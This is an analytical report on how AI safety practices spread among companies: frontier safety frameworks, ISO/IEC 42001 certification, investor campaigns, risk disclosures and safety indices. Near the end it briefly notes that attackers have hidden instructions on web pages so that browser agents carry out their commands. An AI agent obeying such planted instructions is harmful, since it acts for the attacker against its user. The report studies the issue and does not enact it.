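Companies also agree more on some dangers than on others. Eleven frameworks mention biological or chemical weapons, and eleven mention cyberattacks or malicious software. About half cover the danger that AI could speed up AI research, which might make models more capable faster than people can make them safe. Only a few cover models that manipulate people or deceive their developers.

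Some of the wording suggests direct copying, though similar words alone are weak evidence. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and Amazon calls its own "Critical Capability Thresholds". Microsoft rates dangers as low, medium, high or critical, the same four labels OpenAI used in its first framework, but security engineers have long used such labels to rate software flaws.

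Other companies changed the idea to suit their business. Cohere, which sells AI to other companies, wrote about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, several of which could directly harm or embarrass a business customer. It adopted the form of a frontier safety framework but set no thresholds for dangerous abilities and no conditions for a halt, which were much of what made Anthropic's version new.

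If the first framework overlooked a danger, the companies that quickly copied much of it may have overlooked the same danger, and their agreement would make the omission look more reasonable than it was.

### Companies that stayed out

Eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework for severe risks by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six as having published nothing: Mistral in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI in China. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

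Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers. Mistral came last with an F, and DeepSeek also failed. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had signed the Seoul commitments or published a framework.

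Mistral defended itself in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* by saying the index penalized companies whose models anyone can download. Mistral thinks its customers should bear much of the responsibility because they can adapt these models and add the safety controls they need. It also warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" and argued that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

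Mistral has a reasonable point about concentrated power, but it was responding to a bad grade and did not explain why it had no framework. Openness doesn't prevent a company from writing one, since Meta released many downloadable models and still published its framework in February 2025. A developer of open models arguably has more reason to test for danger before release, because it can't take a model back once people have copied it. The controls that customers add for their own employees also don't stop a criminal from downloading the same model and removing its safeguards.

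Mistral may care about a different audience. It signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to keep a safety framework and send it to the EU's AI Office. A company could satisfy officials with such a framework without publishing it in full. Mistral also appeals to European customers who want an alternative to American suppliers, and a framework modeled on Anthropic's may do little to win them.

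Chinese developers may also pay more attention to their government than to foreign critics. The Future of Life Institute thought that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. DeepSeek did not respond to the institute's survey, so its reasons are less clear. The leaders of a company without a framework may still worry about whether AI is safe. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. No chief executive at the other eight companies in the index had signed it.

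### Does reputation explain the spread?

Government pressure explains the timing better than reputation does. Five companies had frameworks before 2025, the year of the Paris deadline, and the number more than doubled that year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the same month, and no scandal around that time would explain why. Naver published soon after its home country hosted the Seoul summit, which also suggests that governments mattered.

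Governments had no penalty for companies that missed the deadline to publish a safety framework, and eight companies missed it. Developers also don't accept everything that governments ask for. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice and did not submit a report under a voluntary scheme set up by the G7 group of wealthy democracies. One difference is that Meta had publicly promised a safety framework, so missing that deadline would have meant breaking its word. xAI also published a framework but did not submit a G7 report.

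This suggests that government persuasion and companies' concern for their reputations worked together. Officials persuaded companies to make a specific promise with a date, so anyone could see who had failed to keep it. The companies that published also tended to be those with more to lose from bad publicity in Western countries. There were exceptions, since Mistral did not publish despite being a prominent Western company, and G42 did although few Western consumers know it. G42's dependence on American technology may explain its choice better than fear of public anger.

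Companies could also have adopted frameworks because they expected laws to require them. This explanation is weaker for Anthropic's first policy, which came before California's legislature took up its main bills on frontier AI, though the EU was already negotiating its AI law. It is more plausible for the companies that published frameworks in 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect that August, and California passed its law in September.

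A company that expects regulation may also want to influence it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, found that the more demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. By publishing frameworks early, developers gave lawmakers a model that developers already found acceptable. This would be a good reason to adopt a norm even if customers never noticed it.

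Companies may also have adopted frameworks because they came to see the dangers. If so, their test results should affect what they do, and there is some evidence of this. Bengio and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. A company interested only in appearances could have avoided running tests that might give such an awkward result.

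Honest learning could also explain why some frameworks leave things out. A company whose models are far behind the leaders has less immediate need to plan for a halt. However, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so the developers of those downloadable models can't put off planning for long.

None of these explanations fits every company. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety, so conviction probably explains much of its decision to go first, although a reputation for caution also helps it attract customers and staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul commitments, which is the best evidence that leading rivals respond to each other without a formal request. Companies that followed later had made a public promise and could copy several existing documents.

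The spread has also stopped well short of the whole industry. METR publishes the names of companies that have not kept their Seoul promise, and the Future of Life Institute grades two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, but neither the list nor the grades had led a thirteenth developer to publish a framework by September 2026. In Granovetter's terms, the remaining companies may have thresholds higher than twelve, or no threshold at all if the audiences they care about don't mind whether they publish a framework.

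## How AI norms reach companies in other industries

Banks, insurers, retailers and manufacturers mostly buy their AI from technology firms. Few of them need a frontier safety framework, because they don't build models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The norms that reach them concern ordinary use, such as keeping a list of the company's AI systems and assessing what harm each could do to customers. These norms can spread widely, because a company that adopts one can require it of all its suppliers.

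### Questions from customers

A large buyer can refuse to sign a contract until a supplier explains how it controls its AI. It can also add rules on AI to its supplier code, the standards it expects every supplier to meet. The supplier may then need the same promises from its own suppliers. This pressure is stronger than most public criticism because the supplier knows which sale it would lose.

*Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology supplier Aventra Group, says that buyers' legal and risk teams often hold up new software for months while they assess it. Aventra had just obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and promised that customers could now skip these reviews entirely.

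*Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* (Ganapini and Butalid, 2025) also predicted that careful companies would have an advantage when customers choose suppliers. It cited a 2024 survey by the accounting firm PwC, in which 46% of the US executives surveyed called competitive advantage a top objective of responsible AI and 44% named risk management. Executives may prefer to describe their motives this way, so the survey is weak evidence of why they act.

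Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging more or refusing cover when a company can't show how it controls its AI, but there is little public evidence that insurers require certification.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a sister body for electrical standards published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organization controls its AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) and *CEDAR-42001* (2026) describe its main parts. An organization has to:

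- decide which activities the system covers, set a policy and make people responsible for it
- assess the risks of its AI, including the effects on people and society where these could be serious
- put controls into practice, with the help of a list in the standard
- check whether the arrangements work and improve them.

Certification is voluntary. The auditor usually visits in two stages, first to review the documents and then to see whether staff follow them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. ISO (2025) has published rules for the bodies that carry out these audits.

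According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a certificate shows that a company has an audited process for finding and treating risks, but it doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. If a health insurer used software to decide which claims to pay, for example, the auditor would ask who is responsible for the software and look for evidence that the insurer had assessed its risks. The auditor would not run old claims through the software to see how often it wrongly refused sick people.

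The standard also leaves it to the company, its contracts or the law to define an unacceptable risk. Two insurers could therefore hold the same certificate while tolerating very different numbers of wrongly refused claims. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the standard also doesn't address whether staff understand the systems they manage.

Customers need to check what a certificate covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its certificate in November 2024 and passed its first yearly audit a year later. The certificate covered four named services, so it was not direct evidence about the company's other AI products.

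It is unclear how many organizations hold the certificate. Aventra put the number at fewer than 400 worldwide in October 2026, but it had just been certified itself and had a reason to make the group sound exclusive. AI CERTs, a trade site, reported that Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic had obtained certificates and that auditors had long queues. In a 2025 survey by BSI, a British company that sells certification, 26% of respondents said their organization was taking steps to align with the standard, which is much easier than passing an audit.

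### When a certificate separates careful firms from careless ones

A certificate is a useful signal only if careless firms expect to lose money by seeking it. Suppose applying costs k, whether or not the firm passes, and a certificate brings in extra profit of g. If a firm's chance of passing is p, applying is profitable when

**pg > k.**

The table uses a cost of $100,000 and an extra profit of $300,000.

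| | Chance of passing | Expected extra profit | Expected result after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 90% | $270,000 | +$170,000 |
| Careless firm, strict audit | 20% | $60,000 | −$40,000 |
| Careless firm, lenient audit | 80% | $240,000 | +$140,000 |

If the audit is strict, only the careful firm applies, and customers can trust the certificate. If it is lenient, both firms apply and usually pass. Customers then learn very little from the certificate and have no good reason to pay extra for a certified supplier.

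A certificate can also become less reliable as more customers demand it. If large buyers refuse to deal with companies without one, the extra profit from having it might rise to $1 million. A careless firm with a 20% chance of passing the strict audit would then apply too, because it would expect to gain $200,000 at a cost of $100,000. Auditors would have to become even stricter to deter it, but companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

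Certification may also cost careful firms less than careless ones, because careful firms already have most of the required processes. But a careless firm can save money by buying ready-made documents. How well ISO/IEC 42001 separates the two depends on whether auditors can distinguish processes that staff use from ones that exist mainly on paper. There isn't yet good evidence on whether certified companies have fewer AI failures, but in the chemical industry, outside certification had no significant effect on accidents.

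This also makes Aventra's promise look risky. A buyer's own review might examine the product, while the certificate covers how the supplier manages AI. Customers who rely on the certificate instead of their own review could know less about the software they buy.

### Two accounting firms

Accounting firms have good reason to want the certificate because clients pay them mainly for work they can rely on. An AI system that invented a figure in an audit would make that work unreliable.

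KPMG (2025) announced that its international organization had obtained the certificate, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had done so. KPMG stressed that this was the first international organization of a Big Four firm, one of the world's four largest accounting networks, to obtain it, and presented this as a sign of leadership in "responsible, ethical, and trustworthy AI". KPMG also advises other companies on AI, so the certificate may help it sell that advice.

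Grant Thornton Austria's *Verantwortungsvolle KI* ("Responsible AI", 2026) gives a similar explanation. The firm wanted clients to know that its new technology was safe and trustworthy, and it described itself as a pioneer in Austria.

Both announcements suggest that the firms cared about their reputations, especially relative to their rivals'. But press releases are meant to impress customers, so they would probably emphasize trust whatever the firms' real motives. The benefit of being first also disappears once competitors catch up. After that, a firm may keep its certificate mainly because clients would wonder why the firm had dropped it.

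### How earlier standards spread

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same general approach as ISO 9000, a family of standards for managing quality. Auditors issued the first ISO 9000 certificates in 1987. By 1993 there were about 27,000 in 48 countries, and by the end of 1999 there were more than 400,000 in 158 countries and territories.

In *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002) studied this growth in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. Certification cost an average of about $187,000 per firm in 1996 and could take more than two years. Some studies found that certified companies improved their quality and their dealings with customers, but others found no gain in customer satisfaction or performance. As with ISO/IEC 42001, auditors certified a company's processes, not its products.

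Guler and colleagues therefore looked for reasons beyond efficiency. They found support for three:

- **Governments and foreign multinationals** had power over companies that depended on them. The European Union built ISO 9000 into its system for approving products, and many governments required it of their contractors.
- **Trade between countries** put firms under pressure from foreign customers and exposed them to those customers' methods.
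- **Competition** led firms to copy rivals in countries that held a similar position in world trade.

The first two match the coercion and professional standards that DiMaggio and Powell described, and the third is a form of imitation.

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* describes how purchasing may have spread the standard abroad. In this account, European firms adopted it first and then required it of their suppliers, including foreign ones. Other firms in those suppliers' countries then wanted certificates too, even if they didn't export to Europe. The account began as anecdotal evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in Europe's share of certificates from 83% in 1995 to 54% in 2000.

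According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), companies held 1,611,729 certificates at the end of 2025 for ISO 9001, the standard in the ISO 9000 family that auditors certify. They held another 739,390 for ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management. If ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same path, it could reach hundreds of thousands of companies without most consumers hearing of it. Because the evidence on ISO 9000 is mixed, such growth wouldn't prove that ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer.

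### Pressure from investors

Investors can ask companies whose shares they own to behave better. In September 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social impact, organized 32 investors to press 44 large digital technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within a year and a half, 19 of the 44 had done so, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Some companies acknowledged that the campaign had caused or hastened their decision. These acknowledgments are better evidence of influence than the timing alone, although the Alliance both ran the campaign and reported them.

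By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion. That figure exaggerates their power, because much of the money is invested elsewhere and nobody has threatened to withdraw all of it. The investors contacted 76 companies, and 52 responded in some way. The largest American cloud companies were especially likely to avoid discussion, perhaps because they are so profitable that they don't need these investors' money. Companies outside the main technology industries mostly preferred to wait and see.

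The alliance also counts how many of the world's most influential digital companies publish AI principles:

| Date of count | Companies with published AI principles |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 33 |
| March 2023 | 44 |
| September 2023 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 71 |
| January 2026 | 77 |

The January 2026 count covered 200 companies, so 38% had principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance did not assess every company in every edition, which may account for part of the rise. According to its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, nine companies published their first principles in 2025, down from 19 in 2024. Uber and Spotify still had none.

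Only 24 of the 200 companies described how they govern AI internally, and none provided evidence of a comprehensive assessment of how its AI affects human rights. Investors seem able to persuade a company to publish AI principles, but that is one of the easiest requests for a company to meet.

### AI in annual reports

Companies in every industry that are listed on US stock markets must describe the main risks to their business in an annual report called a Form 10-K. The Conference Board, a business research group, counts how many members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, name AI as a risk in these reports.

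| Year | Share of the S&P 500 naming AI as a risk |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% |
| 2024 | 58% |
| 2025, filings up to August 15 | 72% |
| 2025, later count | 83% |

Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*, reported the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI risks in 2024, and PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) gives the latest figure. Smaller companies have moved more slowly. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 filings from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024.

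Much of the growth in AI risk disclosure came from outside the technology industry. According to the Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, the number of financial companies naming AI as a risk rose from 14 in 2023 to 63 in 2025. Over the same period, the number rose from 5 to 47 in health care and from 8 to 48 among industrial companies.

Reputation was the most common AI concern among S&P 500 companies in 2025, mentioned by 38% of them, compared with 20% for cybersecurity. The largest group, 45 companies, worried about their reputation if an AI project was poorly integrated or failed to deliver what they had promised. Another 42 mentioned mistakes in AI that customers use, and 24 mentioned privacy. Companies in the first group have a reason to buy AI that works, but this only partly overlaps with buying AI that is safe for other people.

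These filings are also a poor guide to what executives fear most. The law firm Jones Walker notes that companies write them defensively and often compare them with their peers' filings. A warning can protect a company if shareholders later sue, and it takes almost no effort to add. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* found that many of the warnings were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

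There is much less evidence of action. *Emerging Proxy Disclosure Practices & Expectations* (Morrison, 2026) summarizes a review of more than 3,000 US companies, of which only 245, or about 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI. Some boards may oversee AI without disclosing it. But few have much expertise in it, since in 2025 only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors were listed as having AI experience, up from 1.5% in 2021.

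### Reputation or regulation?

Much of this activity may be a response to the law. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its requirements take effect in stages. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found that large European companies had become much more likely to report AI risks since 2023, and attributed this partly to EU rules. Governments also did much to spread ISO 9000, which supports this explanation.

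However, American companies now report AI risks about as often as European ones, and the Conference Board thinks their reasons have more to do with the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission had no specific rules on AI disclosure as of mid-2026, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026). In banking, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that US regulators' 2026 guidance on managing models explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents. An American bank that sets up controls for its chatbot is therefore going beyond this guidance.

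The United States still isn't a clean test of what companies do without regulation. The commission has repeatedly warned companies to describe AI risks accurately, and misleading investors is illegal with or without a special rule for AI. Many large American companies also sell in Europe and often mention the AI Act in their filings.

The spread of ISO/IEC 42001 is somewhat better evidence that customers matter. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that a certificate doesn't automatically mean a company complies with the AI Act. European standards bodies are drafting separate standards for that purpose, and companies that follow them will be legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements. A company that cared only about the law could wait for those standards. But work on ISO/IEC 42001 should make them easier to meet, so some companies may be starting early.

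Regulation is probably the stronger influence in Europe, while concern about customers and investors seems to matter more in the United States. But regulation can also influence a company through its customers. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to supervise their technology suppliers more closely. A European bank might therefore ask a Malaysian software company how it manages AI, and the company might get certified to avoid losing the contract. The company would be protecting its reputation with a customer, but the bank might stop asking if the EU dropped the rules.

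## Whether companies keep their promises

A company can sign a pledge or publish a safety framework and then go on working as before. Sociologists call this symbolic adoption, or decoupling, because the official rules have little connection with what staff do. The idea goes back to John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organizations adopt many policies because outsiders expect respectable organizations to have them. Following these policies in full may be expensive or get in the way of the work. Managers can avoid these problems by keeping the policies on paper, letting staff work as before and discouraging close inspection.

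A company can break a promise that it made sincerely. A chief executive may promise to test every new model, then give the testing team too few people to finish before the launch.

### How reputation can reward an empty promise

Outsiders often see a promise but not the conduct behind it, and then the promise alone earns the credit. Suppose a safety promise brings a company $10 million in extra business and costs $1 million to write and publicize. Keeping it costs another $6 million. If outsiders discover that the company broke it, the company loses $20 million. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, depends on how likely they are to find out:

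| | 10% chance of discovery | 40% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Make no promise | 0 | 0 |
| Make the promise and keep it | +3 | +3 |
| Make the promise and break it | +7 | +1 |

A company that cares only about its reputation will make a promise and break it when discovery is unlikely. If keeping the promise costs $6 million and the company would lose $20 million if caught breaking it, keeping it pays better only when the chance of discovery is above 30%.

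More scrutiny can lead companies to promise less instead of improving their conduct. If keeping the promise cost $12 million, the company would lose a net $3 million by keeping it. With a 50% chance of discovery, it would also expect to lose $1 million by breaking it, so its best choice would be to promise nothing.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether companies had kept their promises to the Biden administration. They covered all 16 signers: the seven from July 2023, the eight from that September, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using phrases from the text, and searched what the companies had published by December 31, 2024 for evidence that they had met each one.

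| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models do dangerous things | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies about dangers | 53% |
| Security of model weights | Protect the files that contain a trained model | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
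| Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognize AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish what models can do, their limits and their proper uses | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Work on safety, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The figure for weight security is uncertain because the paper gives more than one, including 22.9%. They differ because Palantir's score is zero in the text but 100% in the table of results.

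Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 published what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had evidence of red-teaming for every danger named in the commitments, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. This pattern is consistent with symbolic adoption, but also with companies continuing what they were already doing.

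The wording made the promises hard to check. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 76% of the time. Vague commitments caused many of the disagreements. For instance, the companies promised to protect children without specifying what would count as doing so.

### What the scores can and can't show

A score of zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security might keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and it might not be free to reveal what it told a government in confidence.

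A good score doesn't prove that a company kept its promise either. OpenAI earned 67% on weight security, partly because it had publicly described its access controls. Yet Saunders had testified that many employees could have bypassed such controls. OpenAI may have fixed the problem by the end of 2024, but a study of published documents couldn't show whether it had.

Some points were also easy to earn. The high average for watermarking includes companies that had nothing to mark because they make no audio or images. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

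Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the program covered its AI systems. Meta argued that the material it had already made public about its models counted as sharing information with others.

### Why early signers did better

The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, though the first had slightly longer. Wang and colleagues therefore think the first group scored higher because the commitments fitted its existing business better. Some later signers do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

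The early group consisted of Inflection and the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. Those six had the highest scores, averaging 74%. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the later group. One company is limited evidence, but being a large frontier developer seems to have mattered more than signing early. These developers attract the most public attention, so concern for their reputations may have raised their scores. They also have more staff to write reports and more research to put in them.

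### How much safety frameworks promise

Many of the promises in frontier safety frameworks are vague too. SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, graded all twelve published frameworks in Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The 65 criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for not mentioning a practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment to it, with "we will" scoring higher than "we may consider".

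| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

Low scores were partly unsurprising because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A fairer comparison is with what other AI companies already promise. For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had earned, then combined these into a "peer ceiling". If one company scored 60% on testing and 0% on audits, and another scored the reverse, each would average 30% but the ceiling would be 60%.

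| Area | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could triple its score by copying promises that its rivals have already made. The gap is largest in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who checks that decision. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic's described in detail a senior official responsible for risk. Companies may leave out these measures because they would give somebody the power to delay a product. Technical difficulty can't be the reason, because companies in other industries have had auditors and risk officers for decades.

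SaferAI's involvement with G42 is a reason for caution about G42's third place, although the researchers disclosed it and published their reasons for every score. A larger limitation is that they graded only the frameworks, so a careful company could score below a careless one that wrote a longer document. Meta, for example, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study but much lower in assessments that also considered research and testing.

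xAI shows how far conduct can depart from a framework. It had committed to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A draft of its framework also contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained those thresholds. There was no obvious financial penalty, since investors kept funding xAI in the months that followed.

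### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, including research papers, test results, news reports and answers to its own survey. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counted, and the institute averaged the grades, with an A worth 4 points.

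| Company | Grade | Score | Change since winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Same |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Down from C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Same |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Up from D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Down from D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Same |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | Down from D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Down from D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded before |

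Companies did best at sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+, and worst at preparing to control future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause development.

The institute's evidence on whistleblowing shows a clear example of decoupling, which an index that graded only written policies would have missed. Meta's policy for employees who report dangers was reasonable, but the company enforced an agreement that stopped a person from criticizing it. The reviewers also thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba had treated whistleblowers worse than their policies suggested.

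Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Stuart Russell, one of the seven, warned about AI's dangers at a United Nations conference the same week. Reviewers who think nobody knows how to control very advanced AI will naturally give low grades to plans for controlling it. One indicator covers whether companies endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy more than safety. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades secret, so outsiders can't tell whether one or two harsh reviewers pulled the averages down.

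This bias probably affects the grades more than the ranking. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given Anthropic a B, but it would still have noticed Mistral and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. Wang and colleagues and SaferAI also put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. SaferAI isn't a fully independent check, though, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence when comparing frameworks.

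Mistral's complaint that the index penalizes open models has some merit. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the model. But most of the 37 indicators have nothing to do with openness, and a company with open models can still protect whistleblowers or pay outsiders to test its systems. Meta, which had also released open models, finished five places above Mistral.

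### What companies disclose

Outsiders can't check a promise without information about what the company did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 items about their main foundation model, the general-purpose model behind their products. The items include the data used in training and who tested the model for dangers. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

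The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers had made the test harder. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as the year before, and 55 were new. Some companies did become less transparent, however. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

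Companies disclosed flattering information more readily than information about danger. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Companies have an incentive to disclose selectively because good scores attract customers and reports of danger can help people sue them.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so pressure from customers may explain some of their openness. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index, including OpenAI and Anthropic, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one, which fits Harris's story about the companies and the bear.

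The index also weakens Mistral's defense. Companies with open models tend to score higher on transparency, yet Mistral scored only 18. The researchers assessed Mistral Medium 3, which was not available to download, so the low score can't be a penalty for openness.

Information is even scarcer for AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, including web browsers that can shop or fill in forms for a user. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no results from outside testers for 23. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself.

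Many developers instead point to safety work on the underlying model. That work may be sound, but an agent also has memory, uses tools and acts on websites, which creates new dangers. For example, attackers have made a browser agent carry out their commands by hiding instructions on a web page. Leon Staufer, who led the research, said that disclosing abilities fully but saying little about safety is "a weaker form of safety washing". A company can use a model's good reputation to sell a product that nobody outside the company has tested.

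### Do rankings change what companies do?

The creators of these rankings hope embarrassment will lead companies to improve. When the first transparency index came out in 2023, co-author Rishi Bommasani said he hoped comparing companies with their competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and took the top five places in its index, which gives companies credit for answering. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that taking part "shows that they care", though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which most needed to improve, did not reply, and xAI failed to reply for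 the first time since the index began. This makes the grades harder to interpret, since xAI's fall may partly reflect its failure to reply.

The number of companies submitting reports to the transparency index fell from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other companies, and a third said its team was too busy. The second excuse isn't very convincing, because IBM and Writer also sell to other companies and disclosed a great deal. Anthropic answered the institute's survey, where it came first, but didn't submit a report to the transparency index. Companies may be more willing to cooperate with rankings in which they expect to do well.

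Of the eight companies the institute had graded before, only Meta received a higher grade. Four received lower grades and three stayed the same. Meta's new framework described threats in more detail, and the company offered rewards to people who found flaws related to catastrophic risks. A lower grade doesn't always mean worse conduct, because the institute made the index somewhat harder by adding indicators on safety incidents and military use.

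The transparency index has more examples of improvement. In 2023 Amazon scored 12 and AI21 Labs 25, the two lowest scores among the six companies assessed in all three editions. By 2025 they had reached 39 and 66. But Meta and OpenAI, which had started at the top of this group, fell to the bottom. If poor grades shame companies into improving, companies with good grades may feel less pressure to improve. Some of this could also be chance, because companies with unusually high or low scores tend to move closer to the average next time.

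The law is the strongest alternative to reputation as an explanation for better safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Meta might have improved its framework to meet legal requirements even if nobody had graded it.

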